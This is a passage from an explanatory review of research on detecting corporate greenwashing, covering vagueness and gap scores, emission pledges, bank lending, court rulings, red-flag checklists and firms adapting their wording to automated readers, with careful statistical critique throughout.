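| Renewable share of energy | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Environmental share of investment | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Variation explained (adjusted R²) | 24% | 32% | 9% |

The flagship indexes, such as the FTSE 100, cover the largest listed companies in Britain, Germany, France and Spain. With the CDP grade, companies in these indexes had much larger gaps than similar companies outside them. The result for TCFD support is less reliable because only 19 of the 200 companies weren't supporters. Profitability, the share of women on the board, independently validated targets and the number of analysts following a company dropped out of the model.

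For the last column, the researchers kept the same companies and emissions but replaced the CDP grade with an environmental score from LSEG, a financial data company. The difference between index members and other companies disappeared. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki conclude that a finding of greenwashing depends on which rating is used.

The performance side stayed the same, so the whole change must come from the talk side. Compared with otherwise similar companies, index members do 0.76 standard deviations better on CDP's rating than on LSEG's. This may be because prominent companies have more staff to complete CDP's questionnaire, which would widen their gaps even if their emissions were no worse than anyone else's.

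The two versions of the gap have a correlation of 0.54, but this overstates how well the ratings agree, because half of each gap is the same emissions figure. Even two talk scores unrelated to each other and to performance would produce gaps with a correlation of 0.5.

The LSEG score may not measure talk. Chen, who uses it under its earlier name, Refinitiv, says it covers emissions, innovation and resource use. Other researchers use ratings of this kind on the performance side of the formula. The swap therefore changes what the gap measures as well as who does the rating, and it can't show which result is closer to the truth. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki say that deciding between the ratings would require a performance measure independent of all of them.

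They regard the result for renewable energy as the most robust because it still holds after the change of rating. But renewable energy may already be reflected in the emissions figure. Suppose a company has 100,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions, 100,000 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions from electricity, and €1 billion in revenue. Its intensity is 200 tonnes per € million. If it buys renewable electricity for half its needs, its market-based Scope 2 emissions fall to 50,000 tonnes and its intensity falls to 150, so its gap narrows even if its CDP grade doesn't change.

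The purchase would make no difference if the figures were location-based. The study doesn't specify which kind it uses, and changing the rating can't settle the question because both versions include the same emissions. Repeating the analysis with Scope 1 emissions alone would remove purchased electricity from the performance measure.

How the researchers chose their model is another reason for caution. They started with 36 candidate variables, some of them different forms of the same quantity, and searched 421 specifications for ones that explained the gap well with few variables. Ordinary significance tests assume that the model was chosen in advance, so after a search like this they make results look stronger than they are. Testing 20 unrelated variables one at a time at the 5% level gives a 64% chance that at least one appears significant.

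Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki respond that their theory had named the four surviving characteristics beforehand. A very strict correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 421, giving about 0.0001. This is too severe because many of the specifications overlap. Of the four results with the CDP grade, only index membership passes, and that result disappeared when the rating changed.

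## Whether firms that talk more or more vaguely perform worse

A gap score combines talk and performance into one number, so it can't show whether companies that talk more tend to perform better or worse. Two theories of disclosure make opposite predictions.

According to voluntary disclosure theory, companies that perform well disclose more because they want investors to know it. Suppose half of a country's steelmakers have cut their emissions deeply, and banks that want clean borrowers can't tell which half. The clean companies can publish audited figures and ask for cheaper loans. The others can't match those figures without lying, so they publish none, and banks learn to treat missing figures as a bad sign.

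According to legitimacy theory, poor performers disclose more because they need public approval and risk losing it. For example, a steelmaker whose dust pollutes a nearby town may publish pages about its respect for nature. Vague claims help such firms keep public approval because nobody can disprove them.

In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq describe the evidence as mixed and argue that both theories can apply to the same company. A utility might write a long report that gives exact figures for its wind farms and general phrases about its gas plants, so researchers need to test the amount of talk and its vagueness separately.

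### Climate initiatives and vague commitments

Bingler and colleagues tested whether companies involved in three climate initiatives have a lower Cheap Talk Index (CTI), the share of their climate commitments that are vague. Companies volunteer for two of the initiatives. TCFD supporters publicly back the disclosure recommendations, and companies in the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) announce emission targets that a third party verifies. In the third initiative, Climate Action 100+, a group of investors chooses companies, mostly very large emitters, and presses them to act on climate change.

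The researchers expected all three to be associated with less cheap talk. The table gives the differences in CTI for fiscal years 2010 to 2020, taken from the slides by Bingler and colleagues.

| | No financial controls | With financial controls | Involvement one year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action 100+ target | −0.063 | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| TCFD supporter | +0.035 | +0.039 | +0.025 (borderline) |
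| Science-based target | −0.009 (not significant) | +0.001 (not significant) | −0.003 (not significant) |

The differences are small. In two of the three columns, being a Climate Action 100+ target lowers the index by about 0.04, as much as relabelling one vague paragraph as specific in a report with 25 commitment paragraphs.

The result for Climate Action 100+ may reflect which companies the investors chose. Suppose the ten largest companies in a sector have scored 0.40 every year since 2010 and the rest 0.45, perhaps because large companies employ more people to collect data. In 2018 the investors pick those ten, and no company changes its wording. A regression that compares companies within a sector and year would still show targets scoring 0.05 lower. The slides list terms for each country and for each sector in each year, but none for individual companies, so this problem could affect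 the results. The difference also shrinks from 0.063 to 0.036 when the researchers add financial controls, though the sample shrinks too. Comparing each company's reports before and after it became a target would be a better test.

TCFD support is associated with more vagueness, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that supporting the recommendations requires little, so companies with nothing precise to report can join for the good publicity. Another is that the recommendations encourage companies to describe committees and procedures, which a classifier may label as vague commitments. In 2017 to 2020, after the TCFD had published its recommendations, the difference is smaller and at most borderline significant (+0.021 without controls and +0.025 with them). It is larger, between 0.059 and 0.085, in versions of the analysis without country terms.

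Science-based targets may still have an effect, even though the test found no clear one. The margin of error, inferred from the p-values, is roughly 2 percentage points either way. If a company with 8 vague paragraphs out of 20 adds one precise paragraph about its new target, its index falls from 0.40 to 0.38, a change too small for this test to detect reliably.

In their blog post for the Principles for Responsible Investment, Bingler and colleagues wrote that TCFD support "led to" more cheap talk and that being a Climate Action 100+ target led to less. They also reported a slight decrease a year after companies set targets through SBTi, but the estimate in the slides is a third of a percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The abstract of their published article is more careful and describes the results as associations.

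### Vagueness, emissions growth and bad news

If companies that write more vaguely perform worse, their emissions should grow faster. Bingler and colleagues compared each company's CTI with the change in its emissions in the same year.

| | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Total emissions, including Scope 3 | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.32 |

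Over the whole decade, the slides show no link between vagueness and emissions growth. From 2017 to 2020, vaguer companies had faster growth in total emissions. If the slides report growth as a fraction, a CTI 0.10 higher goes with growth about 3 percentage points faster. A second version of the 2017–2020 regression also shows a link with Scope 1 and 2 emissions (+0.13), but the slides don't explain how the two versions differ. They conclude that "cheap talkers increase emissions more" without mentioning the null result for the decade.

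The longer period includes the later years, so the link must have been absent or reversed in the earlier ones. Weighting the periods by their number of observations gives a rough estimate of −0.26 for 2010 to 2016. An investor who avoided vague companies in those years might have ended up with a portfolio whose emissions grew faster.

Total emissions are also the least reliable outcome, because many companies don't measure all of their Scope 3 emissions. A retailer that starts counting emissions from its suppliers' factories reports a large increase even if the factories emit no more than before. If companies that had just started counting these emissions also wrote more vaguely about them, the regression would show the same link.

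Even if the link is real, its cause is unclear. Companies write their annual reports after the year has ended, when managers may already know that emissions rose. They might then avoid precise language, which would fit legitimacy theory. But a company could also be vague because it has no plan, and its emissions could rise for the same reason.

Bingler and colleagues found a similar link with bad news. They scored environmental incidents from RepRisk's database by severity, novelty and reach, and companies with higher scores had a higher CTI in the same year. The slides present this as bad news leading to more cheap talk, but a same-year comparison can't show which came first.

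They also tested whether cheap talk predicts bad news in the following year. The link is borderline in the larger sample (p = 0.08) and clearer in the smaller one (p = 0.01), which appears to cover 2017 to 2020. However, the regression doesn't control for earlier bad news. An oil company with a leaking pipeline could be in the news for two years and write vaguely in both. The data would then show vague writing followed by bad news, even though the leak caused both.

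### Which companies make commitments

Hassani and colleagues applied Bingler and colleagues' classifiers to one recent report from each of 828 US-listed companies. More than 90% of companies in the higher classes for Scope 1 emissions made commitments, compared with 82.3% in the lowest classes. Heavy emitters were also somewhat more specific. Hassani and colleagues had expected heavier emitters to make fewer commitments, or vaguer ones.

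The researchers labelled a whole report as making a commitment if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs did so, and as specific if more than 40% of them were specific. For tone and targets, the cut-off was 30%. These thresholds are arbitrary, and a report with 39% commitment paragraphs gets a different label from one with 41%.

A report that is specific under this rule can still have the worst possible CTI. Suppose a report has 20 climate paragraphs. Nine are vague commitments, nine give precise figures for past emissions without any commitment, and two do neither. Commitments and specific paragraphs each make up 45% of the total, so the report counts as both committed and specific. But every commitment is vague, so its CTI is 1.

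Some of the published figures also need checking. The four shares for tone add up to only about 80% of companies. The description of the rule for classifying targets appears to swap two labels, so that a report mostly about net zero is labelled "reduction" and a report mostly about reduction is labelled "net zero". If the analysis used the swapped labels too, the finding that 76.2% of companies disclose net-zero targets is about ordinary reduction targets instead.

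In *Corporate Green Pledges*, Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026) also found that heavy emitters promise more. They used GPT-4 to search 44,605 environmental news articles from 2005 to 2023 for green pledges, which they define as new, clear and actionable commitments to cut direct emissions significantly. The search produced 7,166 pledge events, each identified by company and date. About 11% of the listed US companies they could match with financial data had made at least one pledge. Those companies emitted an average of 3.85 million tonnes a year, compared with 0.16 million for the others.

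Much of that difference comes from size and industry. Two-thirds of utilities had made a pledge, compared with 5% of financial companies. Heavy emitters were still more likely to make pledges after Bauer and colleagues controlled for industry and size. Hassani and colleagues mostly compared companies by one characteristic at a time, so their result may be partly due to large companies both emitting more and making more commitments.

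Bolton and Kacperczyk, whose work Bauer and colleagues discuss, found the opposite in an international sample, where greener companies made more commitments than others in their industry. When Bauer and colleagues repeated that analysis with the same kind of data for US companies only, heavy emitters again made more commitments. The difference in results therefore seems to come more from the choice of countries than from the use of news articles, but it is unclear why American companies would behave differently.

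The US results are consistent with legitimacy theory, but heavy emitters may also talk more because they have more emissions to cut and more investors asking about them. The theories differ more clearly on what should happen after a company speaks. If companies talk mainly to defend a bad record, their emissions shouldn't fall faster afterwards.

### Whether emissions fall afterwards

In *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2022) studied climate talk on earnings calls. A version revised in March 2026 covers 4,921 companies around the world from 2002 to 2024. The researchers separate the climate talk that a company's characteristics would predict from the rest, which they call discretionary. For example, if a company's size and industry predict four mentions of the climate and its managers make ten, the other six are discretionary.

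Companies with more discretionary talk later reduced their emissions more. The link was strongest for unscripted answers to analysts, perhaps because managers can't answer unexpected questions without knowing the company's plans. In an earlier version of the paper, Dzielinski and colleagues report that only answers still predicted emissions after the 2015 Paris Agreement. They suggest that climate talk in prepared remarks had become routine by then.

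In industries where cuts are difficult, such as energy, emissions fell only over longer periods. Dzieliński and colleagues interpret this as slow implementation rather than pure greenwashing. Researchers who followed energy companies for only a year could therefore wrongly conclude that the companies were not acting on what they said.

In a January 2022 version of their paper, Dzieliński and colleagues found that the link was strongest for Scope 2 emissions. If they used market-based figures, some of the improvement may reflect firms buying renewable energy certificates rather than using less energy.

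Bauer and colleagues measured how emissions changed after each company's first pledge. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares this change with the change over the same years at companies that hadn't yet made a pledge. Relative to those companies, emissions were 9% lower after one year and 14% lower after five, but they didn't necessarily fall by that much. If a company went from 100 to 95 tonnes while similar companies without a pledge went from 100 to 110, its emissions would be 14% lower by this measure.

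Emissions followed similar paths in the years before the pledge, which makes it less likely that companies merely announced cuts that were already under way. Bauer and colleagues still don't claim that pledges cause the cuts, since a company may have made its pledge because it had already decided to close a coal plant.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 14% estimate has a 95% interval from about 1% to 27%. Bauer and colleagues also give five alternative estimates for the five-year effect, which use other methods or leave out controls. These range from 5% to 10%, and only one is statistically significant, but all five have the same sign as the 14% estimate.

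The five-year result also covers only companies that made their first pledge by 2018, because the data ends in 2023. GPT-4 found about 150 pledge articles a year through 2018, compared with more than 1,000 a year from 2021. Companies that pledged when few others did may have been more serious than those that joined later.

Many of the articles that GPT-4 flagged as pledges may not contain one. In a test on 1,000 articles, human readers agreed with only 76 of the 143 that GPT-4 had flagged, and GPT-4 missed 19 others. Five models, four of them newer, later labelled the whole collection, and all five flagged only 1,350 of the 7,571 articles that at least one had flagged. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but an article wrongly flagged in 2012 could also date a company's first pledge years too early.

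Utilities and energy companies had the largest reductions after five years, about 35% and 40% when converted from the logarithmic estimates. Chemicals and manufacturing showed no clear reduction, even though both are carbon-intensive. The industry results need some caution because one looks impossible. In telecommunications, the estimated fall in emissions was 0.87 thousand tonnes per million dollars of revenue, but the average company in that industry emits only 0.02 thousand tonnes.

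Some companies moved in the opposite direction from the average. One of Bauer and colleagues' examples is Microsoft's 2020 pledge to become carbon negative. The company's emissions have risen since.

Companies can also emit less than their peers and still miss their targets. In a paper for the investment firm Lazard, Orszag found that most large US companies weren't cutting emissions fast enough to meet their commitments. Suppose a company promises to halve its emissions in ten years, and after five years it has cut them by 14% while its competitors have made no cuts. It would compare well with its competitors, but equal yearly cuts toward its target would have reduced its emissions by 25% by then.

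### Banks' reports and their loans

Most of a bank's effect on the climate comes from its customers, so researchers need to look at its loans. In *“Glossy green” banks*, a 2023 European Central Bank working paper, Giannetti, Jasova, Loumioti and Mendicino used ChatGPT to measure how much euro-area banks emphasised the environment when describing their lending policies in annual and sustainability reports. They compared the results with AnaCredit, a registry of loans across the euro area that includes loans to small companies, which studies based on large shared loans leave out.

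According to a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, banks with greener reports didn't lend more to green companies. These banks already had large exposures to polluting ("brown") industries, and they then increased the share of their loans to those industries and reduced the share to green ones. Outside agencies also tended to give these banks better environmental ratings, so a researcher who used ratings to measure performance might have reached the opposite conclusion.

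A bank could defend such loans by saying that polluters need money to become cleaner. The researchers looked for signs that borrowers were doing so, such as heavy investment, research spending or SBTi membership, and found no evidence that this explained the loans. Banks with greener reports were also especially likely to keep lending to "zombie" polluters, companies in poor financial health that might fail without the loans. These banks didn't appear to charge polluters higher interest rates or impose stricter terms.

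This fits legitimacy theory better than any of the results on companies' own emissions. But it doesn't show that banks write green reports to hide their loans. A bank with many polluting customers may write more about the climate because it faces more questions about it. If it also keeps lending to those customers, the same pattern would appear without any plan to deceive. Its reports would still give readers the wrong idea about where its money goes.

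### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict one another directly.

| Study | Text | What the researchers measured | Performance compared with other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingler and colleagues | Annual reports | Vague share of commitments | Faster growth in total emissions, but only in 2017–2020 |
| Hassani and colleagues | Mostly sustainability reports | Commitments and specific statements | Higher emissions among companies with commitments |
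| Dzieliński and colleagues | Earnings calls | Unexpected climate talk | Larger cuts in emissions afterwards |
| Bauer and colleagues | News articles | First pledge | Lower emissions afterwards |
| Giannetti and colleagues | Banks' annual and sustainability reports | Emphasis on green lending | More lending to polluting industries |

Bingler and Bauer appear to conflict largely because they studied different kinds of statements. Bauer and colleagues searched for clear, actionable pledges, so they excluded many of the statements that raise a company's CTI. About 88% of the articles they found describe new investment, and only about 10% give no specific information on how the company will cut emissions. Both studies could be right if only precise pledges predict emissions cuts, but Bauer's main emissions results combine all first pledges, so they can't confirm this.

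Stock prices provide some indirect evidence. They rose by about 0.15% on the day of a pledge that described investment, and by a statistically insignificant 0.04% when the pledge had no specifics. Bauer and colleagues conclude that investors discount vague promises. But the 0.04% estimate is so imprecise that the true rise could be as large as 0.15%.

The results also depend on whether researchers compare companies with each other or follow them over time. US companies that make commitments emit more than others, but those that made pledges later emitted less than they otherwise might have. Legitimacy theory could explain why these companies made statements, and voluntary disclosure theory could explain why the statements were informative. A study with only one year of data, like Hassani's, can't separate the two explanations.

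Another possible explanation for several of these results is that companies are more careful about what they claim when outsiders can easily check it. Bingler and colleagues found their clearest link in total emissions, which include hard-to-measure Scope 3 emissions, and the bank study found its strongest results for loans to small polluters. Utilities' emissions are easier to check, and they fell sharply after pledges. But the researchers didn't design their studies to test this explanation, and poor Scope 3 data could produce part of the same pattern.

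Timing may matter too. Prepared remarks on earnings calls stopped predicting emissions after the Paris Agreement, and the link between vagueness and emissions growth appears only from 2017. Both changes would make sense if every large company came to be expected to talk about climate. But that wouldn't explain why vaguer companies' emissions seem, from the rough calculation above, to have grown more slowly before 2017.

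The stock market's opposite reactions are also hard to explain. Bauer and colleagues found that share prices rose after green pledges, while Dzieliński and colleagues found that they fell after discretionary climate talk on earnings calls. Dzieliński and colleagues suggest that investors take such talk as a sign of costly changes ahead, but the pledges usually involved costly investment too. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of text by scoring the same companies' reports, calls and pledges and comparing them all with the same emissions data.

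## Whether a high score shows greenwashing

Even if vague companies do emit more on average, that doesn't show that any particular one misled its readers. To get from a company's high score to an accusation of greenwashing, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The company's text is vague or unusually positive.
2. Its performance is poor.
3. The text and the performance data concern the same matter and the same period.
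4. The text would mislead a reasonable reader.

Together, these four premises support the conclusion that the company greenwashed, at least if greenwashing doesn't require intent. A vagueness index measures only the text, and a gap score also measures performance, so anyone who calls a company a greenwasher because of a high score assumes the other premises. Even if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 0.8⁴, or 41%.

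### Testing the premises

A text can be vague because a lawyer was careful. Suppose the engineers at a paper maker write, "We will cut Scope 1 emissions by 30% by 2032." The company's lawyer, worried about being sued if the project runs late, changes the sentence to "We aim to reduce our emissions over time." The plan and its budget stay the same, but the company's Cheap Talk Index goes up.

Husselbee (2026) explains in *Carbon Reduction Commitments and Greenwashing Liability in the United States* that US courts dismiss very general statements as "puffery", promotional language that no reasonable consumer would rely on. In 2024 a court considered two claims on the packaging of a Walmart seafood product. It dismissed the complaint about "we're on a path to becoming a regenerative company", calling the phrase "corporate blather", but let consumers challenge "100% Sustainably Sourced". A specificity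 classifier would probably give a low score to the first claim, which the court considered too vague to sue over.

Courts may be too lenient toward vague claims, because fifty vague sentences together can leave an impression that no single one would. A Massachusetts court refused to dismiss a case over Exxon's advertising because it would not rule that the ads were puffery before seeing the evidence. But vagueness alone doesn't show that anyone was misled.

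Poor performance can be misleading too. Suppose a heat pump maker doubles its output while its emissions rise from 100,000 to 140,000 tonnes. It has promised to halve its total emissions by 2035 and is building an electric furnace that will open in 2029. A study of emissions growth would rank it among the worst performers, although its emissions per heat pump have fallen by 30% and it is doing what it said it would.

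The company might still miss its target, for instance if demand grows faster than it expected. In a case about Coca-Cola's recycling goals, the D.C. Court of Appeals distinguished between a company that tries to meet its goals but fails and one that "never even intended to do anything that could achieve them". Only the second could be challenged for falsely stating its present intent. A court can look for that intent in budgets, contracts and internal emails, which a program that reads annual reports doesn't have.

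Sometimes the text and the performance data are about different things. Suppose a brewery has cut its water use by a third and writes three enthusiastic pages about it, but has done nothing about its gas boilers. If a researcher subtracts its emissions performance from a general score for environmental tone, the gap will be large even though every sentence about water is true. A similar problem arises when the text and the data refer to different years. Emissions in 2025 may show that a company is off course for its 2040 target, but not that it has broken its promise.

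The shoe company Allbirds won a case partly because of such a mismatch. It had published the components of the calculation behind its "Low Carbon Footprint" claim. The plaintiff argued that Allbirds should have counted more sources of emissions, but didn't argue that it had miscounted the ones it included. The court called this a criticism of the method rather than evidence of a false statement.

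The Massachusetts court in the Exxon case reasoned that an accurate statement can be an unlawful "half-truth" if it omits important context. Husselbee says courts haven't yet decided whether this applies to a company that claims to be net zero but leaves out its supply chain. A researcher who finds that a pledge and an emissions total have different scopes therefore can't ignore the gap or treat it as deception.

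Whether a text misleads people depends on what else they read. The Erb Institute's *Are companies’ ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?* quotes Lyon and Montgomery, who define greenwashing as communication that "misleads people into adopting overly positive beliefs" about an organization's environmental record. If a mining company's chair writes a glowing letter opposite a table showing that emissions rose by 12%, the letter doesn't mislead investors who look at the table. A New York court dismissed claims over Evian's "carbon neutral" label because a reasonable consumer who read the whole label wouldn't take it to promise zero emissions.

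Researchers could test this premise by giving one group of people the mining company's full report and another group only the table, then asking both how emissions had changed. If the first group guessed a fall of 5% and the second a rise of 11%, the report would be misleading, whatever its score for vagueness or tone.

### Why there are so few verified cases

Calamai and colleagues found that no dataset of verified greenwashing cases exists, so researchers can't check a scoring method against companies known to have greenwashed and others known not to have. Instead, they have tested their programs on intermediate tasks such as spotting vague commitments. A program can do these tasks perfectly and still be useless for detecting greenwashing, because nobody knows how often a vague or cheerful report is misleading.

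Calamai and colleagues say such a dataset is hard to build, partly because the definitions are vague and the information needed to judge a claim is often spread over several documents. To check Apple's description of a watch as "carbon-neutral", for example, a labeller would need Apple's definition of the term, its calculation of the watch's emissions, and evidence about the projects that sold Apple offsets, which are credits for reducing or removing emissions elsewhere. Consumers who sued over the claim lost in February 2026 and have appealed. According to Husselbee, the court said they had to give plausible grounds for thinking that the specific offsets behind the watch hadn't worked, and a general argument that offsets are unreliable wasn't enough.

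Judging such evidence takes expertise, and experts may disagree. Publishing the result is also risky, because a company named on a public list of greenwashers could sue for defamation. Researchers who label paragraphs as "non-specific" don't have this problem, which may be one reason there is so much more work on vagueness.

The closest thing to a set of verified cases is the 90 marketing claims that Fornasiero (2024) collected in *Exploring the effectiveness of Large Language Models in greenwashing detection*. Fornasiero labelled 48 as greenwashed because a reputable campaign group or a public authority had accused the company. The other 42 had a relevant third-party certificate and no formal accusation. An honest company's claim would therefore be labelled as greenwashed if a campaign group had wrongly accused the company.

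Fornasiero tested four language models, each with and without access to the companies' sustainability reports. Their balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The most elaborate method, which split each claim into facts and looked for evidence on each, did worse than prompting a model to judge the claim directly.

*EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher accuracy on 51 claims from the same collection, but its systems could decline to answer. A language model without access to company reports judged only 15 of the claims and was right on 93% of those. The best system, which could search the reports, judged 39 and got 36 right, or 71% of all 51 claims.

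To get more data, Kaoukis and colleagues had a language model write 620 claims based on news articles and label them. Their best system answered 63% correctly, counting abstentions as failures. A program that always answered "not greenwashing" would have scored 64%, because 395 of the claims have that label. Abstaining is sometimes right, so the comparison is a little unfair to the system. But a high score on this test would mainly show that one model's answers match another's labels for claims that no company made.

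### Rulings as labels

Calamai and colleagues propose using judgements that others have already made, such as news investigations and the records of regulators like Britain's Advertising Standards Authority. The people who make these judgements have often seen evidence that isn't in the company's report, and a researcher who cites a public ruling is less exposed to a defamation claim than one who makes a new accusation.

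But many court cases end without a decision on whether the claim was misleading. These are some of the American cases that Husselbee describes:

| Claim | Outcome so far | Was the claim misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart's "regenerative company" slogan | Dismissed as too vague | Not decided |
| Etsy's climate claims | Dismissed because buyers hadn't shown that they paid extra | Not decided |
| Exxon's image as an environmental leader, New York City | Dismissed because the advertising wasn't tied to a sale; on appeal | Not decided |
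| Exxon's green advertising, Massachusetts | Continuing | Not decided |
| Delta's "carbon-neutral airline" | Allowed to continue | Not decided |
| Tyson's net-zero pledge | Settled | Not decided |
| Evian's "carbon neutral" label | Dismissed because a reasonable consumer would understand it | No |

Only the Evian ruling gives a usable label. If a researcher labeled a company honest whenever a complaint was dismissed and a greenwasher whenever one survived, Exxon would be labeled honest in New York and a greenwasher in Massachusetts for similar advertising, because the two laws cover different things.

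American decisions on the facts also mostly concern specific claims, because courts dismiss vague ones early. A classifier trained on those decisions could learn to treat dates and figures as signs of greenwashing, while the Cheap Talk Index treats them as signs of honesty.

The most serious problem is that companies are labeled as greenwashing only if someone caught them. Suppose there are 1,000 consumer brands and 1,000 industrial suppliers, and 200 in each group mislead people. Campaigners and regulators watch the brands more closely, so they catch 30% of the misleading brands and 5% of the misleading suppliers. The dataset then labels 60 brands and 10 suppliers as greenwashing, and labels the other 330 misleading companies "honest". A classifier trained on it would learn that brands are six times as likely to greenwash, though the true rates are equal.

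Real data show signs of this pattern. For their *Dataset of “Determinants and forecasting of corporate greenwashing behavior”*, Eckberg, Dorfleitner and colleagues (2025) collected greenwashing accusations made in the news and on social media from 2011 to 2023 against companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies. They scored the severity of each accusation from 0 to 1 and stress that they made none of the accusations themselves. The accompanying paper, *Determinants and forecasting of corporate greenwashing behavior*, finds that greenwashing measured this way is more common among larger companies, those that disclose more, and those in consumer-related industries. These companies may greenwash more, but they also have more critics and publish more for those critics to read.

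Regulators can reduce this bias by checking companies without waiting for a complaint. Calamai and colleagues mention a 2022 Australian sweep of 247 businesses, which found that 57% had made misleading environmental claims. If a regulator chose businesses at random and published each claim with the reasons for its judgment, including the claims it considered acceptable, researchers would have something close to the dataset they need.

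### What a flag on nearly every company can show

Without verified cases, some researchers use a checklist of warning signs. Brown, Hsu and Manya (2026), in *Red Flags in Green Promises*, combine data on companies' disclosures, plans, performance and lobbying. They raise a red flag when a company

- has no interim target
- leaves Scope 3 out of its target
- has no plan for meeting the target
- relies on offsets without specifying how it will use them
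- covers carbon dioxide but no other greenhouse gases
- lobbies against climate action
- isn't making meaningful progress.

Trellis' *Greenwashing risk is widespread, survey of 3,500 companies finds* covers 3,574 companies with some kind of climate pledge. The most common flag was for Scope 3, at 70% of companies. Others included offsets (40%), missing interim targets (21%) and lack of progress (20%). Only 4% of companies had no flags.

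A regulator would learn almost nothing about whether a company was misleading people from knowing that it had a flag. Suppose 30% of pledging companies mislead people and every one of those has at least one flag. The chance that a flagged company is misleading is then 0.30/0.96, or 31%, barely higher than the 30% for all pledging companies. The same problem affects a study that the Climate Social Science Network describes in *Environmental claims, climate promises, and 'greenwashing' by meat and dairy companies* (2026). The study classed 98% of recent environmental claims by major meat and dairy companies as greenwashing. That figure may be a fair criticism of the industry, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two dairy companies.

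The 96% also depends on the number of checks. If 37% of companies failed each of seven unrelated checks, the share that passed all seven would be 0.63⁷, or about 4%. A company could therefore be among the 96% even if it did better than most on six of the seven.

Brown told Trellis that the researchers had set a low bar for avoiding each flag. For example, a company could avoid the offset flag by giving any detail about how it would use offsets, however poor the plan. The low bar makes the high total a more worrying sign about climate pledges, because so many companies failed easy tests. It also means a company without a flag may still have a bad plan.

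The flags don't measure deception either. A company that writes "our target covers Scopes 1 and 2 only" gets the Scope 3 flag, although it has told readers exactly what it is promising. Ambitious companies also get the offset flag more often. According to Mirova's *Red flags in green promises*, a summary of the study, 69% of companies with net-zero pledges had this flag, against 40% overall. This is unsurprising because a company that promises to reach zero usually needs some way to cancel its last emissions, while one that promises a 20% cut doesn't.

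Which flags a company has, and how many, are more informative than whether it has any. Mirova reports that 99% of fossil fuel companies had at least one flag, only slightly more than the overall 96%, but 57% of them were flagged for obstructive lobbying, compared with 18% of North American companies. About 12% of pledging companies had four or more flags. That is few enough for someone to read all their reports, but without verified cases nobody can say how many of these companies mislead people. Mirova adds that a missing Scope 3 target counts the same in every sector, even where these emissions matter little.

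### When companies know that a machine is reading

Scores could also become less reliable once companies know about them. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studies how American companies respond to automated readers of their financial filings. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. The researchers identified machine downloads by finding internet addresses that downloaded reports in batches.

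In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Cao and colleagues report that companies expecting more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for a program to process. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, machine readability was 0.24 standard deviations higher. They found no such link for downloads by people.

The strongest evidence comes from a list of words that count as negative in finance, which Loughran and McDonald published in 2011. After investors' programs came to use the list widely, companies with many machine readers began to avoid the words on it. They did not begin to avoid the words in an older Harvard dictionary, which human readers had known for years. A general preference for cheerful language would probably have led them to avoid both sets of words.

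The published version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* adds a second test, based on the release of the language model BERT in 2018. It also reports that companies adjusted their tone more when they had more to gain (such as when they needed outside finance) or less to lose (such as when their risk of lawsuits was lower). These results concern the tone of financial filings, so they don't show that companies already write for climate classifiers. But a published vagueness score would create the same incentive if investors used it, and companies could run their drafts through the public ClimateBERT models before publishing them.

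A company's easiest response would be to add details that carry almost no risk of a lawsuit, such as an exact count of new light bulbs. Such details lower the score as much as a promise to halve emissions.

Suppose 50 of 100 companies will miss their targets. Before the score is published, 35 of those 50 write vaguely, and so do 15 of the 50 that will meet theirs. A vague company has a 70% chance of missing its target. After publication, 20 of the 35 add trivial details and no longer count as vague. This leaves 15 vague companies that will miss their targets and 15 that will meet them, so a vague company now has a 50% chance of missing its target, the same as companies in general. The score no longer predicts which companies will miss their targets, even though average vagueness has fallen and the reports seem to have improved.

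Adaptation can help readers. If a company adds an interim target to remove a red flag, readers can check its progress sooner. Brown described the study to Trellis as "more of an invitation" for companies to show some credibility than an attack. Researchers who publish scores could therefore reward details that would be useful even if a company provided them only to improve its score, such as the share of emissions that a target covers. They could also test their methods on reports written before the score existed, since companies couldn't have adapted those reports to it.

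### Fair uses of the scores

A score can help people decide which reports to read first. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are misleading, and has time to examine 100. If it picks them at random, it will find about 10 misleading ones. If it picks the 100 with the highest scores and 30 of those are misleading, it will find three times as many. *Detecting Greenwashing Hints in ESG Reports* offers its indicators to help people decide which reports to assess first, and says that checking claims automatically against outside sources is difficult.

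The regulator should also read some reports with low scores. If it examined 50 of the other 900 at random, it would expect to find about four misleading ones, which would show how many such reports the score was missing. Over several years, these random checks would produce verified cases that didn't depend on complaints.

Researchers can use scores to follow trends across many companies, even if some of the scores are wrong. To find out whether reports became vaguer after a new law, they can compare scores from before and after it, because errors that stay the same from year to year mostly cancel out. They also need to check that companies haven't started wording their reports to get better scores, and to compare them with companies that the law doesn't cover.

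An investor can use a single company's score to decide what to ask it. They could ask the paper maker whether there is a figure behind "over time", the heat pump maker how much it has spent on its furnace, and the brewery why its report doesn't mention the boilers. The answers might clear the company or strengthen the case against it.

The score can't support a verdict until someone has asked those questions. In the regulator's example, 70 of the 100 companies with the highest scores misled nobody. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which reports to read, but not for naming greenwashers. The real error rate is unknown because there are no verified cases to measure it on, and a company's rank can change with the rating that researchers choose. Errors can average out over 1,000 companies, but that doesn't reduce the harm to a company that is falsely accused.

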